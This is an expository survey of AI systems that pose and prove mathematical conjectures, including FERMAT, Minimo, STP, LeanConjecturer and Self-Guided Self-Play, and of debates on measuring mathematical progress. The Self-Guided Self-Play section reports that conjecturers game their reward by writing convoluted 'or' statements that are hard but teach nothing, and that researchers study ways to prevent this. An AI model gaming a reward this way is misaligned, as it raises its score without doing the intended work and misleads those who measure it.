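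Suppose that α is 2, 3 and 5 on three graphs, and that the best lower bounds so far are 1, 3 and 2. A new formula that gives 2, 2 and 2 improves the bound for the first graph, so Graffiti would keep it. A formula that gives 1, 1 and 2 also holds on these graphs but improves none of the bounds.

This rule doesn't require an opinion about beauty or depth, and it eliminates a trivial bound once the program has a better one. Graffiti's conjectures led to a good deal of further research in graph theory and mathematical chemistry, which is some outside evidence that the rule works. But the rule only tests whether a statement is informative about a particular quantity. People chose the quantities and supplied the graphs.

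### FERMAT: searching for the measure itself

People devised Lenat's heuristics and Graffiti's rule. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) instead use a program to search for a measure of how interesting a piece of mathematics is.

Their environment, FERMAT, gives a program a few definitions to start with. At each step the program can build a new definition, state a conjecture, or send a conjecture to an automatic prover. FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions. One of them adds "there exists", which turns "x times z equals y" into "there is a z such that x times z equals y", meaning x divides y. Another four rules make conjectures, for example that one property implies another. The number of possible combinations grows so fast that the program must be selective.

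A measure of interest is a function I(m, S), which gives a score to a new item m in the light of the theory S built so far. The program uses these scores to decide what to develop next. To find out whether a measure is any good, Tsoukalas and colleagues use a list E of well-known mathematics. The program earns a reward R of 1 when it produces an item on the list and 0 otherwise. The best measure is then

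I* = argmax E[Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ],

where the E on the right stands for an average over many sessions, t counts the steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make early finds count for more. In words, the best measure is the one that leads the program to the most items on the list.

The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write the measures of interestingness as short Python programs. FERMAT tests each measure in 60-second sessions, and the model writes new ones based on the most successful so far. An earlier system, FunSearch, introduced this method. Every eight rounds, the new version, EvoAbstract, also has the model pick out useful pieces of the best programs for later programs to reuse.

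For comparison, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested several measures that people had written for HR, a discovery program from 2000. One of these, applicability, is the share of known cases that satisfy a concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, primes score 25% and even numbers 50%, but "equal to itself" scores 100%, so the measure can favor trivial concepts. Another, comprehensibility, is 1 divided by the number of steps used to build the concept.

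The table gives the average number of listed items that each method reached per session. The first two columns are for number theory, starting either from only zero and counting or from basic arithmetic. The third is for a finite field, in this case a number system with 27 elements.

| Measure | Zero and counting | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
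| Applicability | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Searching for a measure clearly helped. Starting from basic arithmetic, FunSearch's measures reached about five times as many listed items as random choice did. The evidence for EvoAbstract, the researchers' own addition, is weaker. It did worse than plain FunSearch from two of the three starting points, and its lead of 1.6 items from the third is small compared with a standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs. EvoAbstract tended to improve early and then get stuck because the model kept reusing the pieces it had saved.

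When GPT-4o had to write a measure without feedback, its programs did worse on average than counting the steps. They tended to reward long constructions and well-connected concepts, which led the search away from the list. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

Even the best measures fell far short of a mathematician's judgment. With them, the program found multiplication, divisibility and, when it started from basic arithmetic, the primes. But they scored equality too highly, which produced many redundant or empty statements, and the program found few of the conjectures on the list.

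People compiled the list. For number theory, it contains 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, and the researchers put together 67 items for the finite field in a similar way. Even EvoAbstract's 24 items are only about 13% of the number theory list. A measure can score well on such a list by favouring whatever is close to the starting definitions, which may be why comprehensibility scored best of the handwritten measures.

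A bigger limitation is that FERMAT would give no reward for a new concept as fruitful as primality, because the concept would not be on the list. Lenat made the same point about the Newtonian simulator. The list is useful for checking whether a measure agrees with mathematicians where their opinion is known, but agreement on elementary number theory may not carry over to new mathematics. Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved separate measures for each starting point, so their main results don't show whether a measure learned in number theory would even pick out good concepts in finite fields. Testing this would be a useful first check.

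### Problems that people have already picked

Most current tests of AI on research mathematics avoid having to judge which problems are interesting by using ones that mathematicians already care about. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) collects open research problems, many named after the people who posed them, such as Friedgut's conjecture on influential coalitions and a conjecture by Chen and Li about finding the best of several options by repeated trials. These problems are unlikely to be trivial, because specialists have named them and failed to solve them.

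A solver's score still depends partly on how the benchmark's designers divide such problems into items. The 68 conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom took from the Erdős list come from only 65 problems. One is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. All three are sound statements, but a proof that the answer is 6 would settle all of them, which is one more item than GPT-6 Astra solved in the whole benchmark.

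In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, all from a model it had not released and many with Lean proofs that let other people check the results. But 722 is not a score unless we know how the problems were selected and how many the model tried. The share solved from a list that mathematicians had drawn up in advance would indicate how much of what they wanted to know the model could supply. If the model or its developers had instead picked problems that looked within reach, the number solved would mainly reflect how many such problems exist. This is the same difficulty as with the model that chose its own sums, except that here every answer may be new.

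### Tao's objection

Some mathematicians, most prominently the Fields medallist Terence Tao, object to treating solved problems as the measure of progress. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other medallists. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but they object to the aims of the AI companies.

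Tao went further in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (2026), he argued that mathematicians solve problems to serve larger aims, although problem-solving has long been among the most visible parts of their work. He said that any more "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" would now damage the field in the long run. Bumiller, in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, reports that Tao is currently doing very little mathematics of his own. An AI-generated summary above her article adds that he fears companies are using mathematics mainly to test their models, and that young mathematicians may lose years of work.

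This is a version of Goodhart's law. When people did all the solving, the number of solved problems was a fair guide to progress, because a solved problem usually meant that somebody had understood something new and could explain it to others. A system trained to solve problems can raise that number without anybody understanding more.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, explains why this would matter even to people who only want answers. He argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack a crucial piece of understanding can't work out what they need to know. If he is right, people will need more than correct answers to decide which question to ask next. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, discuss a related worry, prompted by OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium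 Prize Problems. They ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people claim it has solved chess and Go. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the aim of chess stays fixed, while mathematicians keep changing what they want to find out.

The Indian Express also spoke to two academics in India, neither of whom answered Tao's argument directly. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science worried about young researchers, who have had little time to adapt, and about what cheap access to such a model would do to journals. Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi warned against both celebration and doom, and asked whether ordinary academics could use such systems.

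The best defence of counting solved problems is probably that outsiders can check them. Nobody has a comparable check for understanding, so a company that claimed its model had deepened mathematics would be much harder to prove wrong than one that published a proof. This is a good reason to keep using open problems as tests, but a weaker reason to train on them alone, which is the optimisation Tao objects to.

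Programs that pose their own theorems need a proxy for interest, since mathematicians haven't agreed on what is interesting. Self-Guided Self-Play has a language model score how elegant a statement is. Minimo and STP instead use difficulty, which they estimate from the prover's solve rate.

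## Minimo and STP: programs that pose theorems and prove them

A prover that practises on a fixed list of theorems eventually stops improving, because it has already proved the ones within its reach and learns very little from its failed attempts at the rest. In 2022, OpenAI addressed this by having its researchers collect statements of varying difficulty, the hardest of them similar to those in miniF2F, a test based on high-school olympiad problems. A neural network searched for proofs, trained on the ones it found, and searched again. The network improved greatly over eight rounds and raised the best score on miniF2F from 29.3% to 41.2%.

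In Minimo and STP, a conjecturer writes the practice statements as the prover improves. Both systems aim for conjectures that are hard but provable, and use the current prover to identify them.

### Minimo: starting from the axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Minimo, a system designed to learn mathematics without human examples. It starts with only the axioms of a field, written in a formal language where every expression has a type, such as "number" or "proposition". A single language model writes the conjectures and guides the search for proofs. The model's parameters are random at first, so it begins with no training in mathematics or the notation.

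Such a model would normally write gibberish. Minimo prevents this with constrained decoding. At each point in a statement, a program uses the types to work out which continuations could still lead to a complete statement, and the model can choose only among those. After "x +", for instance, it may write a variable but not an equals sign. Every conjecture is therefore well-formed, although it may be false, like "0 = 1".

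Minimo then tries to prove each conjecture with a tree search similar to AlphaZero's, with proof steps in place of moves. If the search finds a proof, Minimo calculates how likely the model was to choose exactly those steps. For a proof of n steps, to which the model gave the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the log-likelihood is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ.

A lower sum means a harder theorem. Among the conjectures it proves in a round, Minimo labels the 10% with the least likely proofs as hard and the 50% with the most likely proofs as trivial. Minimo trains the model on the labeled conjectures, then prompts it to generate hard ones.

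Which theorems count as hard keeps changing because the prover also trains on the proofs. If a proof depends on one unusual step, the model might give that step a probability of 1% at first and 50% after some training on similar proofs, and the theorem would no longer be hard. Minimo also labels the hardest tenth of the proved conjectures as hard in every round, so the number of hard conjectures can't show whether the conjectures are getting harder.

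In early rounds, many proof searches fail because the conjecture is false or the prover is too weak. Minimo still gets training data from them through hindsight relabelling. For example, a search that fails to prove a + b = b + a may have derived 0 + 0 = 0 along the way. Minimo stores this result and its proof as if 0 + 0 = 0 had been the goal. This gives the prover another proof to learn from and the conjecturer another example of a provable statement.

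Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures in each of three fields: propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. To test whether the conjectures were getting harder, they needed a measure that didn't change with the prover, so they computed the log-likelihood of the proofs from every round under the model from the first round. By this measure, the later conjectures were harder. Log-likelihood suits this purpose better than a solve rate because a weak early prover would fail at every later theorem, giving them all a solve rate of zero, but would still assign some probability to any proof it was shown.

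The measure has a weakness, however, because it adds up over the steps of a proof. A routine proof of 20 steps, each with a probability of 70%, has a total probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. A two-step proof with one surprising step (1%) and one obvious step (90%) has a probability of 0.9%. Minimo would rate the routine proof as harder, although most mathematicians would probably find the short one more interesting. A conjecturer that learns from these ratings can succeed by writing longer statements that need longer proofs. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026), Minimo's conjectures did become longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

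As an independent check, Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on theorems written by people. The logic theorems came from a textbook by Stephen Kleene, and the arithmetic theorems came from ten levels of the Natural Number Game, a tutorial in which players prove basic facts about whole numbers. Minimo got better at both as it trained on its own conjectures. This is good evidence that the training helped, but the tests are small and elementary. One extra proof in the Natural Number Game raises the score by ten percentage points.

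### STP: from one theorem to the next

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applied the same idea to Lean. Minimo's simplified language allows finitely many steps at each point in a proof, while Lean allows infinitely many. STP (the Self-play Theorem Prover) therefore starts from a language model that can already write Lean proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT. As in Minimo, the same model poses conjectures and tries to prove them.

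The conjecturer receives a known theorem, its proof, and a lemma (a smaller result that the proof relies on), and must write a new theorem related to the first. To teach the model this format, Dong and Ma used pairs of theorems from Lean's library, Mathlib. The two theorems in each pair came from the same file, and their proofs used the same lemma. The earlier theorem served as the input and the later one as the desired output.

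During self-play, most of the seed theorems come from LeanWorkbook, a collection of statements that a program translated from ordinary mathematical problems. It contains about 89,000 statements after Dong and Ma removed duplicates. These statements have no proofs, so only those that the prover has already proved can serve as seeds. One seed was that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. From it, the conjecturer produced the claim that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. This is harder to prove, but the same technique of multiplying out the brackets works.

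In each round, the prover makes 32 attempts at every new conjecture and at every LeanWorkbook statement it has not yet proved. Lean checks the attempts, and the fraction of correct proofs for a conjecture c is its solve rate P(c). The conjecturer then trains on conjectures with 0 < P(c) ≤ 1/4, which Dong and Ma call "barely provable". The prover trains on correct proofs of statements and conjectures with a solve rate below 1/2.

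Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the prover makes eight attempts at each of three conjectures.

| Conjecture | Accepted proofs | Solve rate | Used to train the conjecturer | Used to train the prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 8 | 0% | No | No |
| B | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | Yes, if it passes the other filters | Yes |
| C | 8 of 8 | 100% | No | No |

C is too easy to teach the prover anything. The loop ignores A whether it is false or merely too hard. Only B is worth imitating. If the prover learns from B's proof and succeeds in five of eight attempts in a later round, B becomes too easy as well, although the statement hasn't changed.

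A provable conjecture can also fail every attempt by chance. If the prover succeeds in one attempt out of eight on average, eight attempts will all fail about 34% of the time, while STP's 32 attempts will all fail only 1.4% of the time. But if the prover succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, all 32 will fail about 72% of the time. So the rule misses most provable conjectures at the very edge of the prover's ability, which are the ones the prover might learn the most from.

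### Keeping the conjectures sensible

A needlessly complicated statement can easily have a low solve rate, so STP has further filters. The accepted proof must use the lemma that the conjecturer received, which keeps the new theorem related to the old one. STP also divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the conjecture and removes the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratios, which are long statements with short proofs.

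One of the conjecturer's outputs shows why such a filter is useful. It makes two claims about positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1. The first simplifies to 1/a + 1/b + 1/c ≥ 3/4, which is true but very weak, because the sum is always at least 9. The left side of the second is a sum of three fractions that each simplify to 1/(a + b + c)², which equals 1, so the claim reduces to 3 ≥ 3/4.

In early experiments, Dong and Ma had a different problem. After several rounds, nearly all the conjectures were about manipulating algebraic expressions, even when the seed theorem was about number theory. They now weight the selected conjectures to match the topics of the theorems that remain unproved. If there are m unproved theorems, each one gives 1/m of the total weight to the conjecture most similar to it, as judged by the model's internal representations. If 40% of the unproved theorems are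 about number theory, number-theory conjectures will get about 40% of the weight even if the conjecturer wrote few of them. (A cap stops any one conjecture from getting much more than three times the average weight.)

The human-written problems therefore influence the problems STP invents, because they provide the seeds and determine which topics the conjecturer should cover. Minimo had only its axioms to guide it.

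The prover's training also includes safeguards. It gives more weight to shorter proofs and to proofs that Lean can check quickly, and it gives a theorem with many accepted proofs no more weight than a theorem with one. Dong and Ma also periodically return the model to its starting point and retrain it on all the correct proofs found so far, because it may otherwise lose skills it learned early on.

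### What STP achieved

Over the 48 rounds of the main experiment, STP wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, totaling 51.3 billion tokens (pieces of text). It ran on 32 machines with four of Google's TPU v4 chips each. STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best, 13.1% according to the conference version of *STP*, came from expert iteration, which repeatedly searches for proofs of existing statements and trains on the successes. Dong and Ma also ran expert iteration with the same starting model and number of attempts per round, and STP improved faster.

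However, LeanWorkbook was part of the training material, and the 28.5% counts every statement STP proved at any time during training, so it doesn't measure how well the final model would do on new problems. The maximum possible score is also well below 100%. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable as written. In one, an expression in three real numbers is supposed never to exceed 3√2, but the numbers can be arbitrarily large. If 7 in 20 of all the unproved statements are provable, the highest possible score is about 54%, and STP proved roughly half of what it could have. The sample is small, so Dong and Ma put the maximum anywhere between 38.7% and 68.5%.

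The STP paper also gives a convincing explanation of why self-made conjectures help. In a second experiment, with another proof assistant, Isabelle, a version of the model that had proved about 11% of the collection made 2.5 million attempts at the rest. Only 131 succeeded, so expert iteration would have had almost no new proofs to learn from. By contrast, the prover found proofs for at least 47% of STP's conjectures.

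miniF2F provides a better test of progress because STP didn't train on its test problems. The score depends on how many attempts the prover gets per problem, since one success is enough. With 3,200 attempts, STP solved 65.0%, the starting model solved 53.3%, and a version that DeepSeek had trained further by reinforcement learning solved 54.9%. STP also solved 23.9% of ProofNet's test problems, which are at college level, and 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

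Some of the gain on miniF2F may come from practising on similar problems. STP's training material included the validation problems for miniF2F and ProofNet, which are set aside for development. In the second half of the run, each validation problem had up to 128 times as much influence on the choice of conjectures as a LeanWorkbook statement. A shorter run of 24 rounds that used only LeanWorkbook reached 61.1% on miniF2F, so about eight of the twelve percentage points gained came without adding the validation problems, although the starting model had already seen them.

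Dong and Ma also tried leaving the proofs of generated conjectures out of the final training while keeping the proofs of LeanWorkbook statements. With 128 attempts per problem, including the conjecture proofs raised the score from 58.3% to 61.2% on miniF2F and from 17.4% to 19.5% on ProofNet. These gains understate the conjectures' contribution, because practising on them had also helped STP find the LeanWorkbook proofs.

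These were leading results in early 2025 for systems that write a whole proof at once, but they were soon surpassed. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9% on miniF2F later that year by breaking problems into smaller goals. STP is still useful evidence that a prover can learn from its own conjectures, but it doesn't show that this is the best way to train one.

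### How much of the output survives checking

STP's conjecturer is trained to write provable theorems. Onda and colleagues took a simpler approach and asked a general language model, OpenAI's o3, for variations on the theorems in 40 Mathlib files. They then put the variations through a series of checks.

| Conjectures remaining | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Written by o3 | 12,289 | 100% |
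| Lean can parse the statement | 10,950 | 89% |
| No known or earlier theorem proves it directly | 4,130 | 34% |
| Lean's automatic tactic aesop fails to prove it | 3,776 | 31% |

Most of the loss came from repetition. More than three in five of the statements that Lean could parse followed directly from a theorem in Mathlib or an earlier conjecture.

Onda and colleagues call the remaining 3,776 non-trivial but note that some may be false. A false statement will always pass the last check, because aesop can't prove it. To gauge how many can be proved, they had the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 try to prove each of 192 generated topology conjectures 128 times. It proved 47, about a quarter, and nobody knows how many of the others are true.

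They then trained the prover on these 192 conjectures, later adding 121 more on a related topic. The number of successful attempts more than doubled, from 2,285 to 5,307 out of 24,576, but the number of conjectures with at least one proof rose only from 47 to 50. The prover had mostly become more reliable at theorems it could already prove. On 14 conjectures about a related concept that it had not trained on, it proved nine both before and after the training. Judging the prover by its average solve rate alone would greatly overstate its improvement.

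The raw number of conjectures is even less informative, because it can depend heavily on the prompt. Given one Mathlib file that contains a single theorem, o3 wrote one conjecture, which Lean couldn't parse. When the researchers added the words "as many as possible" to the prompt, it wrote 412, of which 108 passed all the checks.

Even a verified theorem can be trivial. Onda and colleagues list one that assumes a set is semi-open, meaning it lies within the closure of its interior, and concludes that the set's interior lies within the interior of its closure. The conclusion is true of every set, so the assumption is unnecessary.

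### Fewer theorems, but harder ones

Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, studied whether such a loop could find a particular theorem that mathematicians consider important. They chose Olav Njåstad's 1965 result that the intersection of two α-open sets is also α-open. A set is α-open if it lies within the interior of the closure of its interior. They gave o3 the definitions under neutral names such as P2 so that it couldn't recall the result from the literature.

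The Conjecturing-Proving Loop first generates a conjecture, then tries to prove it up to 16 times. Successful proofs go into a growing library, which is added to the model's input before it generates the next conjecture or proof. The model's parameters never change, so it learns only from its input. For comparison, a simpler loop had o3 generate a theorem and its proof together.

With the same budget of 14 million tokens per run, the simple loop produced an average of 328 theorems and the Conjecturing-Proving Loop produced 106. Yet the simple loop never found Njåstad's theorem in 20 runs, while the Conjecturing-Proving Loop found it in five. Ranking the methods by the number of theorems proved would therefore have favored the worse one.

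Kasaura and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let s(T) be the probability that the model writes statement T, and r(T) the probability that one attempt to prove it succeeds. The simple loop produces T in proportion to

s(T) · r(T),

and the loop with N attempts produces it in proportion to

s(T) · (1 − (1 − r(T))ᴺ).

Suppose the model is equally likely to write two statements, but each proof attempt succeeds 80% of the time for one and 5% for the other. The simple loop will produce the easy theorem 16 times as often. With 16 attempts per statement, the easy one is almost certain to be proved and the hard one is proved 56% of the time, so the ratio falls to less than two to one. However, the loop then uses many attempts on difficult or false statements, so it proves fewer theorems overall.

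The library seemed to help as well. When o3 tried again to prove the 2,123 theorems from the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, it proved 99% of them when it could read the library and 91% when it couldn't. This comparison favours the library, because the list includes only theorems that o3 had already proved with the library's help. The difference was more striking for Njåstad's theorem, which o3 proved in 7 of 80 attempts with the library and none of 80 without it. Those attempts used the five libraries that had led to the theorem in the first place, so a typical library might help less. The example proof in the paper doesn't use any of the library's theorems as lemmas, which suggests that o3 had learned ways of proving things from the library.

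However, people had to choose the target, because the loop could not identify Njåstad's theorem as more valuable than the others in its library.

### Hard for which prover?

A solve rate depends on both the statement and the prover. If STP's conjecturer works well, about the same share of its conjectures will be barely provable in round 40 as in round 10. But the share would also stay the same if neither the conjectures nor the prover had improved, and it could stay the same even if the prover were getting worse, since theorems it once proved easily would become barely provable again. Dong and Ma took precautions against forgetting, which suggests that the prover could get worse in practice.

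A growing number of proved theorems is a more promising sign, and Chen and Li give conditions under which a conjecturer and prover can keep it growing. They treat theorems as points in a network. Two theorems x and y may be linked only if every prover f of a given type has nearly the same chance of proving both:

|succ(x, f) − succ(y, f)| ≤ ε.

A prover that has learned one theorem is then likely to be able to prove its neighbours. In the simplest version of Chen and Li's model, the conjecturer moves to a random neighbour. They assume that the network is infinite and that, for any finite collection of theorems, at least a fixed share of the collection's links lead outside it. If training also works well enough in each round, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially.

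This result suggests that such a loop won't run out of material, but it is little evidence that the material is worth having. Chen and Li point out that the growing collection could consist of ever more complicated arithmetic problems. They therefore propose counting the theorems that lie within τ links of something the prover can prove. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems. If the first prover's six are all in the same part of the network and the second's are spread over two parts, the second will have more theorems within τ links.

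This would be a better metric than a simple count, and could show when a conjecturer keeps producing variations on one idea. But it isn't independent of the provers either, since their success rates determine which theorems may be linked. If every prover of the given type has the same weakness, two theorems that a mathematician would consider unrelated can become neighbours.

Another option is to keep the test items fixed by saving the barely provable conjectures from round 10 and giving them to every later version of the prover. The advantage over LeanWorkbook is that every item would come with a proof that Lean had accepted, so none would be impossible. But the test would soon become too easy for later provers. The round-10 prover had to prove each item at least once in 32 attempts, so no item could be far beyond its ability. Unsolved problems, such as those from the Erdős list, don't have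 this limit.

It is also unclear whether STP's hard conjectures would be hard for other provers. One example that Dong and Ma chose to show the conjectures' quality is that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, which follows immediately from the standard factorisation. Dong and Ma admit that the conjecture is unusual and unlikely to appear in any dataset, though they think it may help the model connect algebra with number theory. A conjecture that is useful for training one prover can still be a poor test of others. Giving the same conjectures to several unrelated provers and comparing which are hard for each would show how far the difficulty ranking depends on the prover that produced it.

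Kleene's textbook theorems, the Natural Number Game and the olympiad problems in miniF2F therefore provided an outside check that the loops could not provide for themselves. Results on these problems showed that practice on self-made conjectures helps a system solve problems written by people. They can't show whether the conjectures are any good in fields that these problems don't cover.

Dong and Ma say they want an algorithm that can keep improving indefinitely without more data. They ran 48 rounds, which is far short of that goal, and they needed LeanWorkbook throughout to keep the conjectures varied and relevant. In longer runs, self-made conjectures tend to become less useful for training, a problem that Self-Guided Self-Play tries to solve.

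## Self-Guided Self-Play: why self-posed theorems lose their value

Lean can guarantee that every proof in a self-play run is correct, but the statements may still become less useful for training. For example, a conjecturer could join an easy fact, such as x² ≥ 0, by "or" to five complicated inequalities that are false. The combined statement is true, but a prover that starts on one of the false parts will often fail, so the statement has a low solve rate. A reward for hard but provable statements therefore encourages the conjecturer to write more like it, even though the prover learns almost nothing from proving them.

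Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for about 200 rounds in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* and saw conjectures decay in this way. The group includes Dong and Ma, whose STP ran for 48 rounds and favoured conjectures that the prover solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. The decay is a form of reward hacking, because the conjecturer raises its score without giving the solver anything useful to practise on. The proof checker keeps the solver from learning anything false, so this decay differs from the collapse that wrong answers can cause in systems without a checker.

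### A score for the statements themselves

Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) is the group's attempt to prevent this. Its aim is to solve as many problems as possible from a fixed list of targets. A solver, a conjecturer and a guide all start as copies of one language model. In each round, the conjecturer sees every target that is still unsolved and writes a simpler statement that should help with it. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new statement, and Lean checks them. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems it solved more than half the time. The conjecturer trains on the reward

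R = R_solve × R_guide.

The first factor is 1 − s for most statements, where s is the solve rate, so harder statements earn more. It is zero if all eight attempts fail, because the statement may be false or far too hard. It is also zero if s is among the top 30% in that round, because the statement is then considered too easy. Since this second cut-off is relative, a statement that the solver proves half the time may count as too easy in one round and not in another.

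The second factor is the guide's score for the statement, from 0 to 1. Suppose a convoluted statement and a clear one both fall within the cut-offs. The solver proves the convoluted statement in one of eight attempts and the guide scores it 0.2, so its reward is 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. The solver proves the clear statement in four of eight attempts and the guide scores it 0.9, so its reward is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Without the guide, the convoluted statement would get the higher reward, 0.875 compared with 0.5.

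In practice the guide's scale runs from 0 to 8. The guide rates how relevant the statement is to its target (r, from 0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is (c, from 0 to 4), and whether it has assumptions that the proof doesn't need (d, 0 or 1). The score is

R_guide = r + (2 − c) + (1 − d),

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 brings it to zero. Two or three unrelated clauses joined by "or" are enough for a 3, so the worst statements earn nothing however hard they are.

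The rubric penalizes poor form more than irrelevance. A tidy statement unrelated to its target has r = 1, c = 0 and d = 0, so it scores 4 out of 8. SGS therefore relies mostly on showing the conjecturer a target to keep its statements relevant.

Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's rubric by trial and error. They ran a long test, looked for faults in the conjectures, and changed the guide's prompt to penalize them. They found that the details of the prompt greatly affected what the conjecturer wrote. The rubric is therefore largely a record of faults that people had already noticed, and it might miss new kinds of faults. The researchers also trained the guide on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because it had produced a readable score only about 55% of the time. After that, the guide stayed the same throughout the run.

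### Two hundred rounds on the same problems

The targets came from a large collection of math problems, from grade school to undergraduate level, that a program had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues used two other provers to remove the easy ones. One of these provers also tried to prove the negation of each problem, and they removed the problems it disproved. They took 5,000 of the remaining problems at random and removed those that GPT-5 mini classified as unprovable, which left 3,323.

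The list probably includes some faulty problems. A false problem stays on it if neither model notices the error, and GPT-5 mini had instructions to accept problems with contradictory assumptions, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. As with STP's training collection, nobody knows what score a perfect prover would get.

The model was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same solver on the targets alone, using the best of three reinforcement-learning methods. To estimate where each method would end up, they fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far:

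R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the number of outputs the model has generated, R₀ is the share solved at the start, C_mid sets where the curve rises, and B sets how steeply it rises. The asymptote A is the share the method would eventually solve if the curve continued. SGS has an asymptote of 67.1%, 7% higher than the baseline's, and it passed the baseline's asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds.

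These asymptotes are extrapolations. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the SGS curve to random halves of the data, A varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. Leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered A by 1.6%. SGS's lead over the baseline is much larger than either figure.

After 6.3 million outputs, SGS had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, solved with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which produced about 1,900 outputs per target, although many of these were for practice statements. A target counted as solved if any of its attempts ever succeeded, and the model had been practising for these problems throughout. The result shows that a long enough run can make up for a large difference in size on a chosen list of problems, but not which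 model would do better on new ones.

SGS also solved about 130 of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never solved, or nearly 10%. However, it had 8 million outputs, twice as many as the baseline. Selecting problems that one run missed also favours any other run, even a second run of the same method. Still, SGS made steady progress on these problems from the start, so the extra outputs can't fully explain the result.

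STP was ahead of SGS on the same targets until about a million outputs, when SGS overtook it. That fits the claim that earlier methods work well at first and then run into trouble. However, the two systems also train their solvers differently, so the guide may not be why SGS overtook STP.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of SGS mattered, Bailey and colleagues ran versions without some of them.

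| Version | Conjecturer sees a target | Guide | Conjecturer learns | Targets solved in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | 67.1% (fitted) |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | 65.5% (fitted) |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Fewer than without the guide, more than the baseline |
| No target | No | No | Yes | No more than the baseline |

Without the guide, the conjectures degenerated. Over 80% of them eventually had "or" in the conclusion, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. At around 4 million outputs, the conjecturer also began to produce many more statements that the solver could prove. The researchers could tell that these new theorems were worth little because the extra practice didn't help with the targets. If they had counted only new theorems with correct proofs, the increase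 would have looked like a breakthrough.

The guide clearly kept the statements readable, but its effect on the targets was small. The asymptotes, 67.1% and 65.5%, differ by 1.6 percentage points. If each has an independent error of 1.1 points, the error in the gap is also about 1.6 points, not counting variation between runs. Better evidence for the guide is that the full version had solved more targets at every point in training.

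Showing the conjecturer an unsolved target made a bigger difference than the guide did. The version with neither a target nor a guide wrote many statements that were hard for the solver, but it solved no more targets than the baseline, even though its prompt asked for interesting and mathematically meaningful theorems. Because this version also lacked the guide, the fair comparison is with the "no guide" version, which differs mainly in seeing targets and did much better. The baseline's asymptote must be around 60% or 63%, depending on whether the 7% lead is in percentage points, and in either case most of the improvement came without the guide.

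Freezing the conjecturer prevents it from hacking its reward, but the solver soon learns to prove the kinds of statement the conjecturer writes. Fewer of the statements are then useful practice, and the method reduces to the baseline. In this experiment, freezing the conjecturer did worse than letting it learn without a guide, even though the unguided conjecturer drifted into convoluted statements.

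AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, successfully uses a frozen conjecturer, a Gemini model that writes variants of a problem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as modelled on AlphaZero. For the most difficult problems, it learns from millions of variants before it answers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof trains at this stage only on the one problem and its variants, not on the 80 million general problems it used before. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of an olympiad's six problems, a silver-medal score.

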